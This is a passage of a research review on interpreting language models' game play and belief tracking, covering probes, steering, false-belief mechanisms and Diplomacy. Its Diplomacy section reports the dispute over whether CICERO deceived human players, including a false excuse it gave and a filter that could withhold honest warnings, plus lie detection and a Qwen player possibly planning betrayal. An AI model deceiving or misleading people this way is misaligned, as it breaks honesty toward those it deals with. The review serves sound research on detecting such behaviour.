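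Ni and Zou also pushed the activations towards the unspoken word. This restored the original answer in 41% and 19% of cases in two Qwen models, compared with 8% and 9% for a control word, but had no effect in a Gemma and a Llama model. They warn that a near-zero reading is not evidence that a model no longer represents an idea. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube ran no intervention on their word families, so we don't know whether the hidden words about punishment affected the moves. The lens can also miss things. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested the lens and linear probes on a model trained to signal when it recognised an evaluation, and neither method reliably detected that recognition.

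### A late swing towards cooperation

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) instead followed the choice through the layers. They first had four models play 50-round games against copies of themselves without writing out their reasoning. Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round, while Llama-3-8B cooperated in about 2% of rounds.

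The larger models did respond to their opponents. When paired with Llama-3-8B, each soon stopped cooperating, and nearly every round ended in mutual defection. This response requires very little opponent modelling, since copying the other player's last move would have the same effect.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then examined Llama-3-8B's activations using 100 prompts with invented game histories. In half of them, both players had always defected, and in the other half, the opponent had always cooperated. A probe identified the type of history with an accuracy of 1.000 at every layer. The result is trivial, as they acknowledge, because the opponent's past moves are all the same within each prompt, so a single word reveals the type of history. The result shows that this word is present in the activations, but not whether the model tracks an opponent who sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects.

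They also withdrew a previous version of the paper's claim that a probe could decode the equilibrium move, because the signal came from pooling games recorded with two versions of their code. If, for example, one version of the code formats its prompts differently and also produces more defections, a probe can predict the move by recognising the format. On the 100 new prompts, a probe for the move had nothing to learn, because the model favoured defecting every time, whichever way the opponent had played.

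Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens to compare only the scores for "Cooperate" and "Defect" at each layer, rescaled to add up to 1. "Defect" led through the first 24 of 32 layers. "Cooperate" then surged to 0.952 near the end, but fell to 0.393 at the last layer. They call the surge a cooperative override. The base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, showed a similar surge, so instruction training did not create it.

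The rescaling makes the surge look more decisive than it may be. If "Cooperate" has a probability of 0.019% and "Defect" 0.001%, rescaling raises "Cooperate" to 95%, even though the model is about to write something else. Here, when the model was left to continue from one of these prompts, it wrote "Please respond with your answer" instead of either action.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's results contradict their claim that the size of the last layer's correction matches how models play when they reason first. Llama-3-70B ended with the highest reading for cooperation (0.821) but defected in nearly every round when it reasoned. The readings agree better with play without reasoning, where Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B (0.589) cooperated and the 8B model did not.

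### One direction that controls the choice

To see whether information about the opponent drove the choice, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found the five attention heads that took most from the opponent's past moves and set their outputs to zero. Removing all five shifted the probability of cooperating by 0.041, and no single head shifted it by more than 0.072. Zeroing all 32 heads in one layer shifted it by 0.220, so the procedure itself worked. (In an earlier version it had not. A fault in the code left every head in place, and the published figures were copies of the baseline.)

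The small effect means these five heads are not essential, but other heads could carry the same information. The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a poor game for this test, because defecting is the best move in any single round, even for a model that tracks its opponent perfectly.

A single direction in the residual stream had a much larger effect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos obtained it at layer 22 by subtracting average activations, much as Karvonen did for chess skill. They then fixed how far the activations pointed along it, a method called clamping:

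x′ = x + (c − v · x) v,

where v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and c is the chosen value. Steering adds the same amount every time, whereas clamping always ends at the same value. As c went from −30 to +30, the rescaled probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0.000 to 0.925, and the model's text stayed fluent.

This direction may not be special. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, the new directions agreed closely with one another but were almost at right angles to the original. Clamping along them at +30 raised cooperation to 0.51 at most. They conclude that the original direction is privileged because only clamping along it works so well. But random directions did nearly as much at the same two extremes. One moved the probability of cooperating from 0.858 to 0.038, and another from 0.786 to 0.111. These effects ran opposite to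 the original's, but the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tried only three random directions, and a larger sample would show how unusual the original is.

The direction probably doesn't represent cooperation in general either. In the Stag Hunt, two players earn most by hunting a stag together, but either can safely catch a hare alone. Pushing the model towards "cooperation" in this game made it choose the hare more often.

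### Replacing Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the prompt step by step while keeping the structure of the game. They first removed a sentence stating that mutual defection is the equilibrium, then removed the name of the game, then changed each payoff x to 2x + 1, which leaves the best replies unchanged. Finally, they renamed the two actions as shapes. The table shows how often the first player cooperated, or chose the shape that replaced cooperation.

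| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Game not named | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models cooperated almost constantly unless the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" were replaced. The late swing inside Llama-3-8B also depended on those words. It was nearly identical in the four versions that used them, and absent from the Circle and Square version and from six other games with neutral labels. In those games, the model's final reading mostly favoured whichever action filled the invented history, which looks more like copying than strategy.

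Across the four versions with the original words, the 8B model's cooperation rate ranged from 2% to 100%, while the lens readings hardly changed. The lens prompts had a different format and made-up histories, so the readings need not match the model's play exactly, but the internal swing can't have determined how often this model cooperated.

Other experiments also show that wording can matter a great deal. When *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave models 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas as bare payoffs, they chose the equilibrium move about 91% of the time on average. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates, from previously published rates, that presenting a dilemma as sharing between friends raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points compared with presenting it as business. Payoff size may matter too, despite the rescaling result above, since *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across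 languages* (2026) found that changing it affected how often models cooperated.

The effect is not universal. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), players decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Llama-3.3-70B's contributions stayed at about 94% when the fund was described as a community project. The paper concludes that its models' core behaviour did not change, although the share of o1-mini agents that contributed nothing fell from 69% to 46%.

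A direction that changes a model's move may therefore be tied to the game's wording. A researcher who tested only the original prompt could easily have mistaken the late swing for a judgement about the opponent, such as trust. Swapping the labels would be a stricter test than replacing them. If "Cooperate" names the defecting move, which earns 5 points against a cooperator, a direction tied to the word should push the model towards that move, while a direction tied to cooperation should push it away. To find an opponent model, the researcher would also have to check that the same direction shifts the move correctly under every set of labels in games where the best reply depends on the opponent.

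## Comparing game results with belief tracking in stories

Probes on game-playing networks have mostly recovered facts about an opponent, such as a rating, a card or a habit. Theory of mind also includes tracking what the opponent believes. Researchers mostly use short stories to study how language models represent other people's beliefs, and they now understand some of the mechanisms in detail. It is less clear whether models use the same mechanisms when they play games.

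### One story with two endings

The story of Maxi and his chocolate is a false-belief task, a kind of test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 to find out when children begin to understand other people's beliefs. In a recent version for language models, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker replaces it with almond milk. When asked what Noor believes is in the pitcher, a model should answer almond milk in the ending where she sees the swap and oat milk in the ending where she doesn't.

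A model may be tracking Noor's belief only if it gets both endings right, because it could get one right by always giving the same answer. Always naming the real contents is correct when Noor saw the swap, and always naming the original contents is correct when she missed it.

Language models' scores on such tasks are hard to interpret. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of 40 newly written false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do, but models often failed when researchers made small changes to a classic task. In one classic task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If the bag is made transparent, the person can see the popcorn, but a model may still answer as though the label had misled them. Spelling out what transparency implies corrected many of these errors, so some of them came from a poor understanding of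 transparent bags rather than of beliefs.

### Probing for Noor's belief

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) was an early attempt, now mainly of historical interest, to study what happens inside a model when it reads Noor's story and others like it. Zhu, Zhang and Wang followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and recorded the output of every attention head in Mistral-7B at the last token. For each head, they trained one linear probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

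Many heads encoded whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's view no better than chance, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

That figure suggests that the best heads combine two facts, whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. Noor would agree with the statement if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she missed the swap. As with the pairs of Kings and Queens in the poker example, no weighted sum of the two facts can get more than three of the four cases right, or 75%. But the combination could come from a simple rule, such as choosing the first milk if the story contains "does not see" and the last one otherwise. Zhu and colleagues also picked the best of about a thousand heads, which inflates the top scores a little.

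They then steered the heads towards the case where the character accepts a false statement. The table shows how often the models correctly answered questions about the character's belief.

| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both endings right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
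| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering almost doubled the share of stories for which Mistral got both endings right. With steering, DeepSeek did much better when the character had missed the change but worse when the character had seen it, and the share with both endings right hardly changed. Steering seems mostly to have shifted DeepSeek's general tendency from naming the real contents to naming the old ones.

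Zhu and colleagues also asked Mistral what the character would do next. Steering with the direction from the belief questions raised accuracy from 30% to 40% for characters who had missed the change, which suggests that the two tasks share a representation. However, Mistral was predicting a character's action rather than choosing a move of its own.

### How a model looks up a belief

Zhu's probes don't explain how a model arrives at a belief. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out much of the process in Llama-3-70B. In one of their stories, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model then has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. It appears to do this in four steps:

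1. It marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the jar and beer are first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are second.
2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the position of the word "coffee", where they serve as an address.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies the same marks to the final token. Attention then finds the drink with the matching address and brings back its mark, "second drink".
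4. It uses that mark to find the drink again and fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. The question comes after the story, so it makes sense for the model to label the facts first and retrieve them when needed.

The best evidence comes from a patching experiment. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob comes second. The question is the same, so the right answer is now "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the final token's activations from this story into the original one. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 test cases, presumably because it had already fetched the word. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Copying a drink's name could not have produced that answer. It is the expected answer if those layers hold the mark "first drink",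 because the first drink in the original story is beer.

Another lookback handles what one character can see. If nothing suggests that Bob saw Carla fill the cup, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what he thinks it contains. Prakash and colleagues took activations from a version of the story in which Bob could observe Carla and patched them into one in which he couldn't. Patching activations at the sentence about what Bob can see changed the answer to "coffee" in layers 10 to 23, and patching them at the question did so after layer 31. In the layers between, only patching both changed the answer. The model therefore seems to match information from the two places in those layers, as it does with the drinks.

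A model could use the lookbacks for drinks just as well to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", so they are not specific to beliefs. Only the visibility lookback concerns what someone knows. Characters in these stories may be ignorant but are never mistaken. Prakash and colleagues did, however, extend their analysis to the dataset that contains Noor's story, and to Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B.

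### Separating belief from reality

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied mistaken beliefs directly. A typical text reads: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The researchers randomised the order of the two sentences so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour. They then searched Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2 for small sets of directions along which swapping activations between texts changed the answer.

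One set of directions holds the colour. Directions trained to change answers about Anna's belief were 87–95% as effective at changing answers about the real cup, so they don't encode whether the colour is the real one or the one Anna believes. Another set, which Steele and colleagues call a router, selects between belief and reality at the end of the question. When they copied the router from a text about a different object in a different colour, the model switched in every test from the real colour of Anna's cup to the colour she believed it was, and never gave the other text's colour. Removing the router for belief from OLMo-2 reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

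A probe alone would have been misleading here. In one Qwen model, a linear probe at the colour word distinguished belief from reality perfectly, but the directions that controlled the answer at that word did not.

The router may not be specific to beliefs either. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), directions trained on one kind of context, such as a film, a belief or the past, also controlled the other kinds and kept 71–89% of their original effect. Language models may therefore track beliefs with a general method for keeping several versions of the facts separate.

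### What happens when the wording changes

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the search for characters' beliefs in 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. Probes could detect whether a statement was true from the first layers, but could detect whether the character believed it only from the middle ones. Probes were more accurate on larger models and on models trained further after the initial text prediction. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, though this control would not reveal whether the original probes relied on the words "does not see".

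Bortoletto and colleagues then altered the prompts in four ways: by adding ten random tokens, adding an irrelevant statement, specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story, or revealing what the character believed at first. None of these changes affects the right answer, but some made the probes for characters' beliefs less accurate. The probes for the reader's view were more stable, according to van Duijn and colleagues.

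Steele and colleagues found more stability in a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where a router trained on "believes" still worked when the text used "reckons" or "is convinced" instead. This change in wording is much smaller than replacing a story with a game.

### Predicting an opponent and acting on the prediction

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) found a gap between belief and action before Sobotka and colleagues did. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, they call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. They had older models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same choice. Llama-2 70B predicted that choice 96.8% of the time. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, it still scored 0.97 points per round less than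 the best possible play, about the same shortfall as random play. Acting on its own predictions would have reduced the shortfall to 0.05.

Newer models show a similar gap on harder problems. *EnactToM* (2026) tested seven frontier models as agents that had to coordinate in a simulated environment. On the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of questions about beliefs correctly but completed only 6.7% of the tasks. No model succeeded on all three attempts at any hard task. Completing a task requires more than knowing what a partner believes, so some of these failures probably have other causes.

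Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models may use their ability to reason about beliefs only when the text looks like a theory-of-mind problem. *BASIS* (2026) offers some support, since its models generally gave better help when they first reasoned explicitly about the user's mental state. If this explanation is right, a mechanism that works well in Noor's story could stay inactive in a poker hand, where nobody asks what the opponent believes.

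### Stories and games side by side

| | Stories | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the belief? | A character | Usually the model itself, about an opponent's card, role or strategy |
| Does the model have a stake? | No, it only answers a question | Yes, its score depends on its move |
| Is the truth on record? | Yes, because the writer decides both the facts and the belief | Facts such as cards are. An opponent's belief is on record only if a program logs it |
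| How many levels of belief? | One ("Anna thinks") or sometimes two ("Anna thinks Ben thinks") | None in most probing experiments, though reasoning about a bluff can involve several |
| Does the input state the answer? | Often, or it gives enough for a short rule to find it | Rarely, since moves give only uncertain evidence |

The game results differ from the story results mainly in who holds the belief. When Sobotka and colleagues decoded an opponent's card from a language model, they recovered the model's own estimate of a hidden fact. The counterpart of Noor's belief would be what the opponent thinks the model is holding. A poker player needs to estimate that belief to judge whether a bluff will work, but it is recorded only if the opponent is a program that stores its estimates.

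Adding another level of belief makes the task harder even in stories. In one test, Ben thinks a cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model must answer what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time, and the instruction-trained version was right 94% of the time. Steele and colleagues found that the instruction-trained version used largely the same directions for the colour as in the simpler task. A 14-billion-parameter model used a separate router to select the nested belief, but the researchers could test this in only one model.

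Some experiments combine features of both settings. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, showed models videos of two agents in a grid of rooms, where a closed door could hide a change from one of them. They probed attention heads for the agents' beliefs much as Zhu and colleagues did, but the models watched the agents instead of playing. Sivakumaran and colleagues added cupboards to Overcooked and asked where a player who had left the scene would look for each ingredient. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) put a false-belief test inside a word game and questioned the model instead of probing it.

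### A test of whether the two share a representation

Researchers have tested whether probes for deception carry over to new settings, but no known study has trained a probe on an opponent's belief in a game and applied it to stories, or the reverse. The closest results come from transfer between different questions about stories, as in Zhu's experiment, and between contexts such as belief and fiction.

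A suitable game needs an opponent whose belief is recorded, is sometimes false and affects the model's best move. Suppose the opponent, a simple program, sees a coin placed in one of two boxes. The coin then moves to the other box, and in half of the rounds a screen hides the move from the opponent. The program stores the box where it last saw the coin. Some opponents try to find the coin and open that box, while others try to avoid the coin and open the other box. The model earns a point for choosing the box the opponent opens in half of the rounds, and for choosing the other box in the rest. The prompt states the opponent's aim and the scoring rule, and every combination is equally common.

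For example, the coin may start on the left and move to the right behind the screen, so the opponent believes it is on the left. If the opponent wants to avoid the coin, it opens the right-hand box, and a model that earns its point for choosing the box the opponent doesn't open should pick the left. Across all rounds, the opponent's belief is uncorrelated with where the coin really is, which box the opponent will open, and which box the model should choose. A probe that had learned any of these instead of the belief would score at chance.

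The stories would have the same structure as the games but different wording. A character might leave the room while someone moves keys from a drawer to a basket. As in Zhu's experiment, a statement would follow each game or story, such as "The coin is in the left box" or "The keys are in the drawer". The label is whether the opponent or character would agree, so it means the same thing in both settings.

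The researcher would use a model with at least seven billion parameters, since Steele and colleagues found that smaller ones tracked beliefs unreliably. They would record its activations at the end of each statement, train a linear probe on the games and choose the best layer using other games. They would then apply the probe to the stories without any further fitting, and repeat the procedure in the opposite direction. AUROC is the best measure here, because a weighted sum of "the statement is true" and "the opponent saw the move" scores exactly 0.5 on it. The result would be

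transfer = (AUROC across settings − 0.5) / (AUROC within the target setting − 0.5).

If a story probe scores 0.90 on new stories and a game probe scores 0.78 on them, the transfer is (0.78 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 70%.

Several controls would help to interpret that number:

- A text classifier trained on the games and tested on the stories would show whether shared wording is enough for transfer. An untrained copy of the model would serve a similar purpose.
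- Reworded games would show how much a change of wording costs by itself. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), shortening the prompt lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes on trivia questions by 11.1 points on average. The researcher should also retrain the probe on the new wording, as *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) does for probes of truthfulness, to check whether the information is still there.
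- The same games told as stories about two other players would separate the effect of having a stake from the effect of a new subject.
- Stories about an outdated photograph would test whether the probe is specific to beliefs. A photograph of the keys in the drawer is wrong once someone moves them, but it has no beliefs. If the game probe worked equally well on photographs, it would probably have found the general mechanism that Steele and colleagues describe.

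Low transfer could occur even if the model uses the same mechanism in both settings, because each probe may have picked up features specific to its own setting. Training a single probe on both settings could test this. If it did nearly as well on each setting as the separate probes, the two settings would share a usable direction.

High transfer would not show that the model uses the belief when it plays, because the statement at the end could itself prompt the model to look up the belief, much as the question does in Prakash's experiments. The researcher should therefore also steer the model at the moment it chooses a box, with no statement in the prompt. The steering direction would be the average difference between stories in which the character is mistaken and stories in which the character is right. Pushing the model towards "mistaken" in rounds where the opponent saw the coin move should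 make it switch boxes, from left to right in half of those rounds and from right to left in the other half. Neither a general preference for one box nor damage that made the model choose at random could produce that pattern.

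## Intentions and betrayal in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 places on the map called supply centres. A player who holds 18 of them wins. After each round of private talks, every player gives an order to each of their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at the same time.

A unit can't dislodge an equally strong defender by itself. It needs support from another unit, which may belong to a different player. Players therefore depend on each other's help, but the rules don't force them to give the help they promised. France can agree with England to keep out of the English Channel, agree with Germany to attack England there, and decide which agreement to keep when it writes its orders. England has to estimate what France intends, and much of its evidence comes from messages that France wrote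 to influence that estimate.

### Comparing promises with orders

A game archive records what players promised and what they did a few minutes later, but not what they were planning. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) defines a broken commitment as a move that a player promised in a message, or agreed to, and then left out of the final orders. For example, Germany breaks a commitment if it agrees to move a fleet to Sweden with England's support but uses the fleet to attack England in Norway instead.

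Germany has also broken its promise if it meant what it said but later sent the fleet to Denmark because France had become a threat. The orders show that Germany's final plan differed from its promise, but not what Germany was planning when it made the promise. Distinguishing a lie from a change of mind requires a record of that earlier plan.

Wongkamjan and colleagues studied 24 games that people played with CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy program, and had the human players enter their planned moves before each round of talks. The players also marked which of their own messages were lies and which of the messages they received seemed to be lies.

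| Record | What it can label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Moves planned before the talks | A player's first intention | The talks may change it for honest reasons |
| Messages | The intention a player states | They can be false or vague |
| The sender's own lie marks | Whether the sender meant to deceive | People differ on what counts as a lie |
| The recipient's suspicions | What the recipient believes about the sender | They are a poor guide to the truth |
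| Final orders | The intention a player acts on | They don't show when it was formed |

Recipients were little better than chance at spotting lies. People sent each other 2,276 messages, marked 45 of their own as lies and suspected 162 of the ones they received. Only five messages were in both groups, and random guessing would have produced about three. But the suspicions are valuable as labels for what the recipient believes. A lie that the recipient marked as true is a recorded case of a false belief about another player's intention, which most of the games in earlier sections don't provide.

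Senders reported that only 2% of the messages between people were lies, so accuracy is a poor measure of a lie detector here. Precision (the share of flagged messages that are lies) and recall (the share of lies the detector catches) are more informative.

### CICERO receives its plans as input

CICERO's designers built in a record of its plan at every message. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown et al., 2022) describes a planning module that chooses moves and a separate language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, that writes messages. The two communicate through "intents", which are lists of orders for CICERO and the player it is messaging. The language model receives each intent as text, along with the board and the conversation. In an example from Meta (2022), CICERO plays France and plans for England to support its move into Burgundy, so the language model might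 write a message asking England for that support.

CICERO's planning module first predicts what every player will do. Making this prediction by imitating human players would be risky. Meta gives the example of an opponent who writes that they are glad CICERO agreed to move out of Paris. People usually write this after a real agreement, so a program that only imitated human players might leave Paris even though it had agreed to nothing.

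CICERO therefore adjusts the imitation towards moves that benefit whoever makes them. In each round of planning, the probability of an action a is proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ),

where τ(a) is how likely a human player would be to choose the action after this conversation, Q(a) is how much the action is worth to that player, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. Say imitation gives England a 90% chance of keeping a promise and a 10% chance of attacking, and attacking is worth 0.2 more to England. If λ is 0.1, the weight for attacking is multiplied by e² ≈ 7.4, and its probability rises from 10% to

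0.74 / (0.90 + 0.74) ≈ 45%.

CICERO makes no separate judgement about whether England is lying. It predicts what England will do, and that prediction allows for betrayal.

CICERO then picks its own best move given these predictions. For its partner, it picks the move that is best for CICERO among those the partner is fairly likely to make. The partner's half of an intent is therefore partly a forecast and partly a request. CICERO recalculates the intent whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its own half of the latest version.

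Training the language model required an intent for each message in some 40,000 human games. Bakhtin and colleagues couldn't use the players' final orders as intents, because players may change their plans after sending a message. Instead, they used conversations that seemed truthful to train another model to predict the orders each message implied. On a small test set, its predictions scored 97% for agreement with the messages, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

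CICERO's design therefore includes an explicit model of other players' next moves, so no probe is needed to find it. The language model receives the planned moves as input, so a probe that recovered them from its activations would have found a copy of that input, as with the ratings in Maia-2.

### The dispute over whether CICERO deceived people

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the team, said that its messages always match the actions it currently plans, but that its plans sometimes change (quoted in the LessWrong post *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, December 2022). Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion on the team, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that CICERO performed better when it didn't lie.

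Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read the transcripts and disagreed. In their main example, CICERO plays France and agrees with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then promises to help England if anyone invades the North Sea, and afterward tells Germany that England has been fooled. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because CICERO made the promise after planning the attack.

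Each of CICERO's messages could in principle match its plan at the time, if the plan changed between messages. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later critique, concedes this but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. It argues that what matters is whether CICERO's messages and moves together look like deception and harm the other player.

Much of the dispute is about definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, which doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies CICERO as deceptive because of what it leads its targets to accept, while acknowledging that its designers aimed for honesty. Lewis's statement concerns only whether each message matches CICERO's plan at that moment. Both sides could be right, since a program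 that accurately reports a series of short-lived plans can still mislead people.

There is also the factual question of whether CICERO's plan included helping England when it made the promise. A log of its intents could settle this, unlike the messages Park and colleagues argue from.

CICERO's messages can fail to match its plan. Experts judged that 93% of the language model's unfiltered messages were consistent with the plan, and a filter for contradictions caught only 65% of the bad ones in a separate test. Intents also cover only moves. When a player asked CICERO why it had gone silent during a ten-minute outage, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The reply was false, but its truth didn't depend on any planned moves. The language model may have imitated how people explain an absence.

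Another of CICERO's filters comes closer to deliberate deception than either example. For each candidate message, the program predicts how all the players would act after it and discards messages that would make CICERO's planned move less valuable. This can remove an honest warning of an attack. The filter estimates how a message would change other players' behaviour, which is much of what a system needs to mislead on purpose. But the filter can only withhold messages, and the language model that writes them is not instructed to create false beliefs. Goff also told Vice that CICERO did better even when it openly announced its attacks.

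The broken-commitment rates support the claim that CICERO was fairly honest by the standards of the game. In the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, their software found broken commitments in 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. About half of the software's detections were wrong, so the comparison holds only if its error rates were similar for CICERO and for people. People suspected CICERO of lying in 14.4% of its messages, twice the rate for messages from other people. They knew a program was playing, which may have made them more suspicious.

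I think "largely honest" is a defensible description of CICERO's messages about its moves. The stronger claim that it would never intentionally betray an ally holds only if every betrayal was a change of mind, and we can't confirm that from the published transcripts.

### Working out what an offer is worth

An offer can be suspicious because of what each side stands to gain, however it is worded. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a lie detector on this idea. It translates a message into the moves the sender requests and promises, then uses the part of CICERO that values positions to calculate three quantities.

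Suppose Austria asks Italy for support and promises something in return. Let u_I and u_A be the values of the outcome to Italy and Austria. Then

- bait = u_I(Italy agrees, Austria keeps its word) − u_I(Italy ignores the offer, Austria keeps its word)
- switch = u_I(Italy agrees, Austria keeps its word) − u_I(Italy agrees, Austria betrays it)
- edge = u_A(Italy agrees, Austria betrays it) − u_A(Italy ignores the offer, Austria follows the same plan).

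In an invented example, an honest deal is worth 8 to Italy, ignoring the offer is worth 6, and being betrayed is worth 3. The bait is then 2 (8 − 6) and the switch is 5 (8 − 3). If the betrayal is worth 9 to Austria when Italy agrees and 5 when it doesn't, the edge is 4 (9 − 5). The offer is attractive to Italy but dangerous if false, and Austria would gain by breaking it.

A small neural network combines these values with a numerical summary of the message's text. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained it on about 1,800 messages from twelve human games whose players had labelled their own lies, and tested it on another 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies. They compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, which was given the message, the board and the orders CICERO expected from the sender.

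| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Values and text | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Values and text, with translation errors corrected by hand | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, asked whether the message is deceptive | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama, comparing the sender's proposed and expected orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| An earlier neural network from 2020 | 26.3% | 17.1% |

The detector's 95% precision is uncertain because it flagged only 20 messages, 19 of them correctly. The true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. The detector also missed 61 lies, about three quarters of the total. Of these, 41 contained no explicit proposal, so the detector had no proposal to evaluate.

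Llama was a weak baseline. When asked directly, it called 45.5% of all messages deceptive, and it did only slightly better than flagging the same number at random, which would have given a precision of 8% and a recall of 45.5%. A stronger language model would be a fairer comparison. The table also omits a text-only version of the detector, so it is hard to tell how much the three values contributed.

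The test and training messages came from the same twelve games, apparently without a rule that kept each game's messages together in one set or the other. The network may therefore have learned something about particular players or lies. In a second test on Meta's much larger archive, precision fell to 72.7%, compared with 28.2% for Llama's comparison of orders. The archive has no lie labels, so reviewers checked the flagged messages against the sender's final orders. This test therefore measured broken promises, some of which may have been changes of mind rather than lies.

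The bait, switch and edge values measure a motive for betrayal rather than an intention to betray. In the detector's one false alarm in the first test, Germany made Russia an offer that it could have profited from breaking, but kept its word. A player network's activations could similarly encode how profitable a betrayal would be without representing whether anyone is planning it, so a probe for planned betrayal should have to predict betrayal better than the three values do.

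### Using Gemma to read Qwen's games

The most extensive interpretability work on Diplomacy examines a player's outputs rather than its internals. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-235B to play the full game, including negotiation, and rewarded it mainly for gaining supply centres. Two training runs, one successful and one not, produced 6,400 trajectories. Each trajectory records a game from the trained player's side, including its messages, orders and private reasoning.

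Yan and colleagues gave the text of 900 sampled trajectories from the successful run to a different model, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma. They used an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma, with about 262,000 features, to find features that became more or less active on Qwen's writing as training went on. These included a group that responded to Napoleon, empires and royal titles, because Qwen increasingly wrote like an emperor.

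These features belong to Gemma, not to Qwen. When the Napoleon features are active, Gemma represents something imperial in the text it is reading, but this doesn't show how Qwen produced that text. Similarly, a feature for betrayal could reveal a plan that Qwen had written in its private reasoning, but not one that existed only in Qwen's activations.

To test whether the features described real changes, Yan and colleagues showed other language models two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which was which. They repeated the question with a hypothesis as a hint, such as "the player increasingly adopts an imperial persona". A hypothesis passed if the hint made the answers significantly more accurate.

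| Source of the hypotheses | Number that passed |
|---|---|
| Groups of related features | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Single features | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| A language model that read summaries of the games | 3 of 14 (21%) |

The hypothesis closest to an intention to betray was that Qwen increasingly proposed pacts while secretly planning aggression against the same powers. It came from the summaries rather than the autoencoder, and it did not pass its test (p = 0.65). This result is weak evidence against the hypothesis because the excerpts were only 250 tokens long, and recognising such a plan may require seeing both the friendly message and the private reasoning. The test also measured only change over training, so it would not have detected a player that schemed equally often throughout.

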